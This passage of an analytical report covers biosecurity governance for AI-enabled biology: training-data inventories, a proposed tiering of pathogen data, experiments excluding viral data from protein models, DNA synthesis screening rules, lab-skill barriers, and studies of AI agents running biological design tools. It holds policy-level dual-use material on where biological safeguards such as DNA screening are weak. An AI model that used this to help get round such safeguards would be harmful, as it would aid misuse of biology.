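| Owner | Who controls the data? | An international partnership of data centres |
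| Access | Who can train a model on them? | Anyone |
| Cost of reproduction | What would it take to collect them again? | Decades of laboratory work |
| Abilities | What can a model learn from them? | To predict a protein's shape from its sequence |

A label is the answer that a model learns to predict. During training, AlphaFold received a protein's sequence and predicted its shape. The training software compared the prediction with the label, which was the protein's measured shape, and adjusted the model to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the model could predict protein shapes that nobody had measured.

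The cost of reproducing a dataset matters mainly when access to it is closed. Assuming that measuring one structure costs $100,000, replacing 200,000 of them would cost $20 billion. This does not hinder anyone today, because the originals are free to download. For a private dataset, the same calculation would show how long the owner's advantage might last.

A dataset's size can overstate how much measured data it contains. According to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the open version of its protein model ESM3 learned from 236 million protein structures. That is more than a thousand times as many as the Protein Data Bank contains, so nearly all of them must be computer predictions. Predictions can be useful for training, as they are in distillation, but they pass on the errors of the model that made them. An inventory should therefore count measured and predicted labels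 separately.

Data quality has several parts that can vary independently. *AI-Ready Biodata Is America's Next Strategic Infrastructure* (Holko, Wilbanks and Howell, 2026) distinguishes the reliability of data from their diversity and from how easily researchers can combine them with other data. For example, many genetic datasets come mostly from people of European ancestry. Even if the measurements are reliable, a model trained on them could work poorly for other people. Analysts should also record provenance, meaning who produced the data and with what tools. The National Academies warn that someone could publish falsified results for AI models to learn from, and that the errors could spread as the models' output becomes training data.

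Permission to look at data does not always include permission to train a model on them. The US government's All of Us programme lets approved researchers study volunteers' health and genetic data on the programme's computers. Researchers can build a model there, but at the time of the National Academies' report they could not take it away or use the data to train a model elsewhere.

Any inventory will miss some datasets. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) notes that when companies or states control data, outsiders are unsure what a model could learn to do from it. An analyst should mark such data as unknown rather than absent.

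### Plentiful sequences and scarce measurements

Biologists have far more sequences than measurements of what those sequences do. Machines can read DNA quickly, but finding out what a change in the sequence does usually requires making the altered molecule or organism and testing it. Evo 2 learned from 9 trillion letters of DNA, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026).

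Suppose a laboratory wants to know how every change to a detergent enzyme affects its cleaning power. The enzyme is a chain of 300 amino acids, and each could be swapped for any of 19 others, so there are 300 × 19 = 5,700 possible single changes. At 1,000 tests a week, the laboratory could test them all in six weeks. But there are about 16 million ways to make two changes at once, and testing all of them would take over 300 years.

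Data on viruses have the same imbalance. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* notes that public databases hold millions of viral sequences, but few are linked to detailed measurements of how the virus behaves. The National Academies found in 2025 that models could not reliably predict how easily a virus would spread, and the paper attributes much of this weakness to the shortage of such measurements.

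New datasets can give early warning of new abilities, but this signal has limits. The Protein Data Bank had been growing for decades before AlphaFold appeared, so an analyst could have inferred from its growth which ability was becoming possible, but not when it would arrive.

### The proposal to classify pathogen data

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues propose restricting a small share of new pathogen data before AI developers can obtain them. They reason that a model's abilities closely follow its training data. Computing power and code are widely available, but producing biological data still takes money and expertise, so data may be one of the best places to intervene. Timing also matters because, as Axios notes in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), nobody can recall high-risk data once they are on the open web.

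The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what a model could learn from the data. BDLs are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

| Level | What a model could learn | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants | Managed access, with records of use and limits on downloads |
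| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Verified identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | Approval of each use, inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the natural forms | Screening in advance, with the strictest monitoring |

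In a secure research environment, scientists run their code where the data is stored instead of downloading the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way. The approach has worked well for such studies, but large AI training runs would need much more computing power.

Most biological data would stay at BDL-0, including the measurements of the detergent enzyme. BDL-1 is still fairly broad. The genome of a newly discovered tomato virus would seem to belong there, because plants are eukaryotes, but the genome of a virus that infects only bacteria would not.

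Under the proposal, an independent Pathogen Data Board would write the detailed rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, and a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. Scientists could appeal. Unlike many US research policies, the rules would also bind private companies.

Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing policies for relying on scientists to judge whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", but they use the same words in their own levels. They acknowledge that the Board would have to replace this wording with objective rules that specify the virus families, types of data and quantities.

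Axios reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. But the researchers called for controls on data in general, and *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a version of the proposal in the journal *Science*, says it expands on that call. The researchers' support is therefore not evidence that the five levels are in the right places.

### Evidence from models trained without viruses

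The Arc Institute left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of Evo 2's training data, and EvolutionaryScale removed viral data from the open version of ESM3. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* reports that when researchers asked Evo 2 for sequences of human viruses, it produced only random DNA. This suggests that the exclusion limited the model, but nobody had trained an otherwise identical Evo 2 with the viruses included, so the size of the effect was unclear.

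Maiwald and colleagues, including researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, made such a comparison for ESM-2. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their expected effect on a protein, and the researchers compared the ranking with laboratory measurements. They scored the match by rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows how much the score improved from the smallest model, with 8 million parameters, to the largest, with 3 billion.

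| Training data | Improvement on viral proteins | Improvement on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| All proteins | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| No viral proteins | 0.071 | 0.231 |

Models trained without viral proteins improved with size on those proteins only 36 per cent as much as models trained with them, although the plausible range is wide, at 13 to 60 per cent. On other proteins, they improved 99 per cent as much. At the largest size, excluding viral proteins from training lowered the average score on viral proteins by 0.124. The loss was not statistically significant in models with 150 million parameters or fewer.

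The models differed only in their data, so the experiment is good evidence that the exclusion caused the loss. But the loss varied a lot between tests. Six of the 31 tests on viral proteins account for more than half of the total loss, and those six were all on one family of viruses. On some other families, the scores barely changed. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and data, so chance could explain some of the differences between sizes.

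The experiment does not measure how much harm the exclusion would prevent. A lower score on a prediction test shows that a model has learned less about viral proteins, but no one has established how such scores relate to the risk of an attack. ESM-2 is also weaker on viral proteins than some other models, and the exclusion might affect those models differently.

The results are partly encouraging for the BDL proposal. When the researchers excluded only some viruses, the loss stayed mostly within the excluded families, which suggests that narrow restrictions could have little effect elsewhere. But the excluded data were sequences, which the proposal puts mainly in BDL-1. The experiment did not test the assumption behind the higher levels, that measurements of what viruses do are more dangerous than sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues note that several models already predict viral fitness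 from sequences alone, and say that the levels would need revision if models can learn enough from sequences.

### Objections to restricting data

The National Academies argue that developers cannot feasibly identify in advance which data would give a model a dangerous ability, so they would have to exclude large amounts, which would hinder useful research. The ESM-2 experiment partly answers this objection, because even the broadest exclusion, about 5 per cent of the entries, left performance on non-viral proteins almost unchanged. The objection still holds for research on viruses, because a vaccine designer needs much of the same knowledge as an attacker, and a model without that knowledge is less useful to both.

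Restrictions could also slow the response to an outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting them for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) argues that officials probably could not do this in time. Scientists published the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, and vaccine developers were using such data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. A panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. The exception would work better if it took effect automatically, for instance when a health agency reported an unexplained cluster of cases.

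The proposal covers only new data, so it does not restrict the millions of viral sequences already in public databases. This weakens the case for BDL-1 more than for the higher levels. An actor who cannot get new sequences still has all the earlier ones, but detailed measurements are scarce enough that new ones could make up much of the total.

Rules in one country would also achieve little if laboratories elsewhere published the same kind of data. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the system can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. That would be hard to achieve, but a few countries could still delay the spread of data that only their laboratories can produce.

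Maiwald and colleagues found that later training can restore almost all the performance a model loses when its developer excludes data. They conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard and that controls on access to models or data may also be necessary.

### Biological data as a strategic asset

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* treats biological data as a matter of economic and military competition. It argues that valuable US data are scattered across agencies and laboratories in incompatible formats. It recommends that Congress create a "Web of Biological Data" through which researchers could find and combine them, and fund new data collection, starting with the organisms in five national parks.

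The commission accuses China of using other countries' public data while closing off its own. Its report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), recommends that Congress ensure China cannot obtain bulk and sensitive biological data from the United States. Holko and colleagues see coordination as China's main advantage, but add that its data vary in quality and its rules on genetic data obstruct work with foreign partners.

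The National Academies also call data a strategic asset, but they want high-quality biological databases to be publicly accessible, so the term does not settle who should have the data.

National advantage and misuse risk are separate questions, and a dataset can matter greatly for one and hardly at all for the other.

| | National advantage | Misuse risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | A rival country develops better medicines, crops or materials | Someone becomes able to cause serious harm |
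| Most important data | Large, varied collections that are easy to combine | A narrow set of data on pathogens |
| Whom to keep out | Rival states and their companies | Anyone without a legitimate purpose, at home or abroad |
| Usual policy | Produce and combine more data | Restrict a small part |

A collection of a million crop genomes could be very valuable to a seed company but almost useless to an attacker. A short table of measurements from a dangerous virus might have little commercial value and still belong in BDL-4. A single "sensitivity" score could rate these datasets equally, although they need different protection. For example, barring Chinese companies from the virus data would not stop a malicious user in the United States.

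The two aims can also conflict. Holko and colleagues want more coordinated national data but concede that large collections attract thieves and could help someone design something harmful. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), RAND researcher Guerra suggests pursuing both aims by building "biodata factories" to help cure diseases while giving only legitimate scientists access to the data most open to misuse. This would require classifying data before adding them to a shared collection, because datasets that seem harmless separately may support new abilities when combined.

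## Mapping laboratory equipment, DNA synthesis and practical skill

Even with good data and a capable model, turning a design into a real molecule takes equipment, materials and practised hands.

### From a file to a finished enzyme

The university team has to complete six stages to get a stain-removing enzyme. In the table, "assembly" means joining pieces of DNA into a form that cells can use, and "expression" means having the cells make the enzyme that the DNA encodes.

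| Stage | Equipment | Typical supplier | Main skill | Record left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Computer and design tool | University laboratory or software company | Choosing which designs to test | Files, plus usage logs if a company hosts the tool |
| DNA synthesis | DNA synthesiser | DNA synthesis company | Very little for the customer | The sequence and the customer's name, address and payment |
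| Assembly | General bench equipment | Laboratory supply company | Careful handling | Purchases and the laboratory notebook |
| Expression | Incubators | Laboratory supply company | Keeping cells healthy and uncontaminated | Purchases and the laboratory notebook |
| Measurement | Analytical instruments | Instrument maker or shared facility | Telling a real improvement from an error | Instrument files and bookings |
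| Production | Fermentation tanks and purification equipment | Contract manufacturer | Getting the same result on a larger scale | Contracts, batch records and permits |

Outsiders can learn far more from some of these records than from others. A company that sells the team an incubator learns almost nothing about the project, because laboratories use incubators for many purposes, but the DNA supplier knows who placed the order and the exact sequence. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes a comparison of more than 200 points at which governments or companies could intervene against biological misuse, from pipettes to safety cabinets, in which synthetic DNA looked the most promising.

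### Rating the layer

Six criteria cover most of what an analyst needs to know about equipment or a service: availability, cost, turnaround, reliability, required skill and visibility to suppliers or authorities. The table applies them to two ways the enzyme team could get its DNA. The price per gene is the midpoint of IFP's $70 to $210 range for a typical order, and the other figures are invented.

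| Criterion | Ordering from a supplier | Owning a benchtop synthesiser |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Any customer the supplier accepts | Any buyer the maker accepts |
| Cost | $140 per gene | $50,000 for the machine, then $40 per attempt |
| Turnaround | 10 days | 2 days |
| Reliability | Supplier replaces failed orders | Half of the attempts give usable DNA |
| Required skill | Almost none | Running the machine and checking its product |
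| Visibility | Supplier can review every order | Maker knows the buyer, but may not know what the buyer makes |

The criteria affect one another. Because half the attempts fail, a usable gene costs $80, and the machine saves $60 per gene instead of the $100 it would save if every attempt worked. The team would therefore need to make about 830 genes to break even, rather than 500, which would take more than 16 years at 50 genes a year. The machine is still faster, at an average of four days per usable gene, but it would also take up the time of the team's only technician, whose work is already the bottleneck.

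Analysts should rate each criterion for a specified actor and avoid averaging the six ratings, because a cheap, fast and widely available machine is no help to a group that cannot operate it.

Owning equipment and buying a service also create different risks. A service gives people access to equipment they could not afford or run, but the operator can refuse a customer and keep records. An owner needs more money and skill but has more privacy. The Belfer Center proposes a federal licensing system for sensitive laboratory equipment that would check buyers, require approval before purchase, register owners and track transfers. Regulators would then know who has a machine, but not how they use it.

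### DNA suppliers and benchtop machines

Customers can order gene-length DNA online and receive it by post, so they need no synthesis equipment, although they still have to do the later laboratory work. IFP counts roughly 200 companies that sell DNA of this length, of which 33 per cent are in China, 25 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in the European Union. These are shares of companies rather than of sales, so a country with a few very large suppliers could account for more of the market than its percentage suggests.

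Synthetic DNA is more accurately called a checkpoint than a chokepoint, the term IFP uses. Most engineering projects in biology need it, and the supplier can inspect an order before shipping it. It doesn't fit the strict definition of a chokepoint because a buyer who loses one supplier has many others.

Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory print its own DNA, but staff still have to load the materials, check the product and do all the later work. *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* (Carter, 2023) reported that central suppliers made nearly all synthetic DNA, and in June 2026 IFP still described the number of installed machines as small. An independent paper, *Reagent Supply-Chain Structure for Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (Rossa, 2026), counts nine vendors and eleven device families on sale or in late development. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* identifies competition from central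 suppliers as one of the obstacles to adoption.

If DNA synthesizers become cheaper and can make longer sequences, more laboratories will have a reason to buy them. The main effect on access would be that outside companies would no longer review each order, unless the machines were required to obtain authorization before making a sequence. IFP argues that building in such controls now would be far easier than adding them to thousands of machines later, but says that nobody works full-time on the problem.

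### Automated and remote laboratories

Robots can already do some laboratory work on a scale that people cannot match. In early 2026, OpenAI and the American company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The model chose a batch of experiments, the laboratory ran them, and the model used the results to choose the next batch. Together, the model and the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients for producing a protein. A laboratory running 1,000 tests a week would need about 36 weeks to test that many.

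According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, the ingredients for a gram of the protein cost $698 before the project and $422 after it, a fall of about 40 per cent. These figures exclude the robots and the people who kept the laboratory running. The project also repeated one kind of experiment many times, which is what automation does best. Teran reports that experts think remote laboratories can automate specific workflows but cannot switch between tasks as flexibly as a human researcher. The enzyme team could probably automate the testing of its designs but would still need somebody to prepare unusual samples and work out why a batch failed.

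Ginkgo also sells this automation as a service through its Cloud Lab, which it launched in March 2026. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* explains that a scientist can describe an experiment in plain language and immediately get a price from an AI agent. Such a service could widen access more than a benchtop machine would, because the customer needs neither the equipment nor the manual skill. The service is also much easier to monitor, because the operator sees every experiment.

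AI has so far changed laboratory work less than office work. R&D World cites a survey of 300 industry leaders in which 54 per cent saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, but only 1 per cent saw it doing so in the "wet lab", where scientists handle liquids and living material. Another 13 per cent chose automating workflows and experiments, which overlaps with laboratory work, so the 1 per cent figure probably understates AI's role there.

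The US government has begun to treat laboratory automation as strategically important. National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* (2026) describes a draft rule from October 2026 that would bar Americans from certain transactions with foreign companies that develop laboratory automation, including cloud laboratories. The rule addresses competition between states and would not affect who can become a customer of an American cloud laboratory.

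### How DNA screening works

DNA suppliers compare each ordered sequence with a list of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. They also check the customer's identity and whether the customer has a legitimate purpose. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack explains from experience at a DNA company that if a sequence matches the list, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make it.

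The customer check matters because nearly every flagged order will be legitimate. Suppose ten of every 100,000 orders are malicious, and the software flags 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag nine malicious orders and about 1,000 legitimate ones. Refusing every flagged order would obstruct vaccine researchers and many others, so suppliers have to find out who is ordering and why.

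Checking customers also accounts for most of the cost of screening. Free software can check sequences, but staff have traditionally had to look up each customer's employer, publications and any sanctions. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. For a new customer who places one order of $70 to $210, that would cut the cost of the check from 7–20 per cent of the price to less than 2 per cent.

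Screening software also needs updating. In 2025, researchers reported that AI-designed sequences had exposed weaknesses in the software, and its makers upgraded it before the study appeared.

### The rules in late 2026

DNA synthesis screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to private software from the mid-2000s and describes the later US measures as a series of reactions by government and industry. A federal framework of April 2024 required researchers with government life-sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that screened. Suppliers could declare their own compliance, and IFP says independent tests found that some screened badly. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

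The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that researchers with federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (DNA letters) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
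- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

New benchtop machines will have to refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules could lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was responsible. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

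The policy has three main gaps. First, private laboratories, companies and individuals without federal funding can still buy from anyone. Second, it encourages makers to buy back or exchange old synthesisers already in use, but does not require them to. The Johns Hopkins biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall points this out in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Third, NIST has to write the standards and test both software and suppliers with no guarantee of extra money. A future president could also revise the policy.

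Congress could close the first gap. In January, Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which would cover any company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, whoever funds the buyer. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would update them at least every two years. Auditors would test suppliers at random intervals, and courts could award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company. Neither this bill nor a similar one in the House, H.R. 10197, has become law. NTI wants Congress to merge the two and pass the combined bill early in the term that starts in January 2027.

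Other governments are also working on screening rules. IFP reported in June that the EU's Biotech Act included screening, that Britain had made mandatory screening a priority and that New Zealand had introduced legislation. US rules can influence suppliers abroad. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to the US market could spread screening more widely without a treaty.

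### The argument over mandatory screening

The economic case for mandatory screening is that suppliers pay for screening that benefits everyone. Gammack complains that a company that skips screening may win the order. IFP adds that suppliers have little private reason to worry, since nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

IFP also modelled how the risk changes with the share of suppliers that screen. Raising the share from 10 to 20 per cent made very little difference, but the benefit rose quickly once it passed 50 to 60 per cent, partly because screening also deters people from ordering and helps the police find those who do. If that is right, slow voluntary growth from a low level would achieve little for years. The model relies on assumptions about attackers' behaviour that have hardly any evidence to support them, so the general shape of the result is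 more credible than the exact thresholds. IFP's team also has a stake in the question, as they work for Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects.

A British study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimated that mandatory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year. These figures imply annual costs of about £60 million and benefits of about £210 million. The costs are fairly predictable, but the benefits depend on the probability of a kind of pandemic that has never happened. If that probability were a quarter of the study's estimate, the benefits would fall to about £53 million and screening would no longer pay for itself. If it were four times the estimate, the benefits would be £840 million.

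Support for a mandate is unusually broad. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour, along with Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers' support shows they think the burden is bearable, but established companies may also welcome a rule that raises costs for cheaper rivals. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, among the risks.

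The objections are mostly about cost, delay and how much screening can achieve. The Senate bill tries to limit the burden by allowing faster reviews for established universities and exempting clearly harmless products from customer checks. The enzyme team would probably benefit from both. Gronvall raises a stronger objection. She supports screening but notes that scientists can alter organisms without synthesising DNA from scratch. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

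The case for mandatory screening looks good. Screening costs little per order, and a rule that covers only federally funded buyers leaves out many of the people who most need checking. But an analyst should treat a mandate as one obstacle among several and record which suppliers, customers and machines it covers.

### How much of an obstacle is practical skill?

A project with the right DNA can still fail because nobody knows how to do the lab work. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that people learn biology as apprentices do, by watching someone experienced and by failing repeatedly. Pipetting (moving small, exact amounts of liquid) looks simple, but students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get it right. The result can depend on the liquid's thickness, the speed of the movement and the room's humidity.

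Experienced scientists also struggle to repeat one another's work. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, whose results were published in 2021, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and completed only 50. None of the 193 was described fully enough for the team to plan a repeat without asking the original scientists for details. This is good evidence that published instructions leave a lot out, but weaker evidence about hand skills, because some of the missing details could have been written down and some of the original results may have been wrong.

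Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, respond that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They and their colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, rank them by how long they take to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques such as pipetting | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in the right order and on time | Weeks to months |
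| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local equipment and conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They point out that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems. These numbers show that ordinary people can learn the basics, but not that someone could do so alone and in secret, because most students have teachers, working equipment and colleagues who notice their mistakes.

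The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Olvera's example of pipetting comes from the top of the table, where training helps quickly, but her argument about years of mentorship applies best to the skills at the bottom. Jia and colleagues accept that the need for expert judgement is a real barrier. Assessors need to know which of these skills the project requires. A beginner may also fail for reasons other than a lack of skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that wrong advice from AI models had also held back participants in a laboratory trial.

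Automation mostly replaces the skills that people learn fastest. R&D World reports that the company Parallel Bio is building a laboratory where robots pipette and collect data around the clock while biologists design the experiments. Such robots could take over much of the enzyme team's 22 days of sample handling, but the team would still need an experienced biologist when the enzyme unexpectedly stopped working. Experts at a roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) warned against assuming that impressive AI output will work in practice or that today's bottlenecks will last.

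A map should therefore divide practical skill into several entries. For each one, the analyst can record whether the actor already has the skill, how long it would take to learn, and whether the actor could hire someone, buy a machine or pay a service instead.

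## Testing how the layers work together

A list of layers shows what an actor has, but not whether the parts work together. A group could have a good model, a design tool and a laboratory and still fail because nobody can turn the tool's output into something the laboratory can make. Analysts therefore connect the separate inventories in a dependency graph, where each arrow runs from an input to whatever needs it.

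### Drawing a dependency graph

The analyst starts from the outcome and works backwards, asking at each point what it requires. Some inputs are all necessary, while others are alternatives, so any one of them is enough. The graph has to show the difference, because losing a necessary input stops the work and losing one of several alternatives may not. The enzyme team's graph looks like this when written as a table:

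| To get this | The team needs all of these | And any one of these |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate designs | Data on known enzymes; a design tool | A biologist who can run the tool, or an AI agent that can |
| DNA | Candidate designs | A supplier, or a benchtop synthesiser |
| Test results | DNA; measuring instruments | A technician, or a robot and someone to maintain it |

The graph also contains feedback loops, because test results become data for the next designs. A loop has no end, so the analyst follows it one round at a time.

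The analyst then fits the graph to a particular actor by deleting the inputs it cannot get and estimating how much the others can handle. Suppose the enzyme project has grown. Each week the design tool can propose 200 enzymes, the supplier can deliver DNA for 60 and the technician can test 20. The weekly output is the smallest of the three numbers:

designs tested per week = min(200, 60, 20) = 20

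The next table shows what happens if the team improves one or two parts. All the figures are invented.

| Change | Designs | DNA | Testing | Tested per week | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 60 | 20 | 20 | – |
| Better design tool | 400 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Faster DNA supplier | 200 | 120 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Testing robot | 200 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Four more technicians | 200 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
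| Robot and faster supplier | 200 | 120 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Robot and four more technicians | 200 | 60 | 180 | 60 | 40 |

A bottleneck is the part that limits the output of the whole. At the start, the bottleneck is testing, so the faster DNA supplier doesn't increase output. Once the team has a robot, the bottleneck moves to DNA supply, and the same supplier adds 40 tests a week.

Two parts are complements if improving both gains more than the sum of the separate gains. The robot alone adds 40 and the supplier alone adds nothing, but together they add 80. Two parts are substitutes if improving both gains less than that sum. The robot and the extra technicians add 40 each, but together they still add only 40, because either is enough to use up all the DNA.

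These numbers count tests, not successes. If 5 per cent of designs work, 20 tests a week yield about one good enzyme. A tool that raises the success rate to 10 per cent doubles that yield without any change in the laboratory. Proposing twice as many equally good designs doesn't help, because the laboratory can still test only 20 a week. An analyst who hears that a tool has "improved" should therefore ask whether it produces more designs or better ones.

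An agent that can pick out the promising designs may not need a perfect design tool, according to Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) in the RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* In the graph, filtering and tool quality are partial substitutes.

Automation also often replaces only part of the skill a task requires. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and coordinate the instruments. People still had to build and configure the laboratory, prepare its materials, restock it and deal with a few equipment failures. The operator now needs the skilled staff instead of the customer, so a graph of the customer's capability should include the operator's willingness to do the work.

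Complements are hard to identify because real projects seldom change one part at a time. In OpenAI and Ginkgo's project to make a protein more cheaply, the biggest improvement came when GPT-5 gained internet access, a computer, data analysis tools and the paper that described the existing record. Buntz (2026) notes in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that the team switched to better DNA and a better cell extract at the same time, so we can't tell from this project how much of the gain came from the model. To find out, the team would have had to run the experiment with neither set of changes, with each set alone and with both.

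### Lowering barriers and raising the ceiling

The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief applies this reasoning to AI agents and biological tools, and describes two effects that combining them could have. Agents could lower barriers by helping less skilled people choose a tool, prepare its inputs, run it and interpret the results. This requires no advance in biology, because the tool could already do the work for an expert. Agents could also raise the ceiling by helping experts do things that were previously impractical even for them.

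An invented example shows the difference. The table gives the number of good enzymes that one person finds in a year.

| What the person can use | Beginner | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 2 |
| AI agent only | 0 | 3 |
| Design tool only | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 6 | 40 |

With both the agent and the design tool, the beginner finds six enzymes and the expert finds 40. An expert with the design tool alone could already find ten, so the agent has widened access to an existing capability by helping the beginner find six. The expert's 40 is more than anybody could find before.

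Testing the agent and the design tool separately would miss most of the gain from using them together. Both tests would show no gain for beginners. For experts, they would show gains of one and eight enzymes, a total of nine, while the actual gain from having both is 38.

The expert's gain in this example comes mostly from speed. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that experts can use agents to test and refine far more designs than before. This strengthens the feedback loop, because each round of results improves the next. The gain is likely to be largest where a computer can do most of the checking, because waiting for a technician reduces the benefit of faster design.

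Agents could also change which inputs are available. Some developers limit misuse by publishing only part of the information about a biological tool. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether agents can re-create such tools. If they can, an agent would be a substitute for access to the original.

The Frontier Model Forum concludes that developers should evaluate agents and biological tools together. It applies similar reasoning to monitoring, since a single request to a chatbot may reveal its purpose, but when an agent works through many steps, the warning signs may be spread across the programs it runs and the data it opens.

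### Agents working alone on a computer

Early experiments tested plans rather than tools or laboratory work. RAND (2024) studied whether language models could help non-state groups plan a biological attack. It found that the models' output resembled information already on the internet, and concluded that the models did not substantially increase the risk. RAND wanted future tests to include more models and researchers in order to detect smaller effects. The models of that time could do little besides write text, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

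RAND's newer study, published in June 2026, tested whether agents can choose and operate biological tools. Lee and colleagues gave seven models the software to act as agents, and no person helped them after the first instruction. The study had no human comparison group, so it measured what agents can do rather than how much they help people.

The researchers first asked the agents to name a suitable tool for a job. When the questions described only the tool's function, such as predicting a protein's shape, six of the seven agents scored above 80 per cent on a multiple-choice version with 53 options. On a different set of questions, which described a specific design goal, many scores fell to between 30 and 70 per cent. Part of the drop came from refusals, since these questions deliberately included some risk, but agents that answered nearly everything also did worse.

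The agents then tried to operate two tools, one for prediction and one for protein design, with ten attempts at each version of a task. Many could navigate the software and run it correctly, but few did so every time. A single mistake often ruined an otherwise sensible attempt. For example, one model frequently gave up because it wrongly assumed that its computer wasn't powerful enough.

The researchers also varied how much biology the instructions contained, to imitate users with different levels of knowledge. Extra detail helped with one harmless protein but not reliably elsewhere, and on one task the agents did worse as the detail increased. This suggests that the agents' shortcomings came mostly from careless handling of data and software rather than from gaps in biological knowledge.

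Lee and colleagues scored whether the agents followed a reasonable procedure, but did not make the proteins to see if they worked. In the enzyme graph, this tests whether an agent can replace the biologist who runs the design tool. The agents often could with these two tools, but the study did not cover DNA, testing or the finished enzyme.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with paid biologists working without AI on three computer-based tasks in DNA design and laboratory automation. The biologists had a doctorate or equivalent experience and at least two years of programming in Python. They had up to five hours per task, and between nine and 13 of them completed each one.

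| Type of task | Biologists' average | Models' averages |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DNA design | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 |

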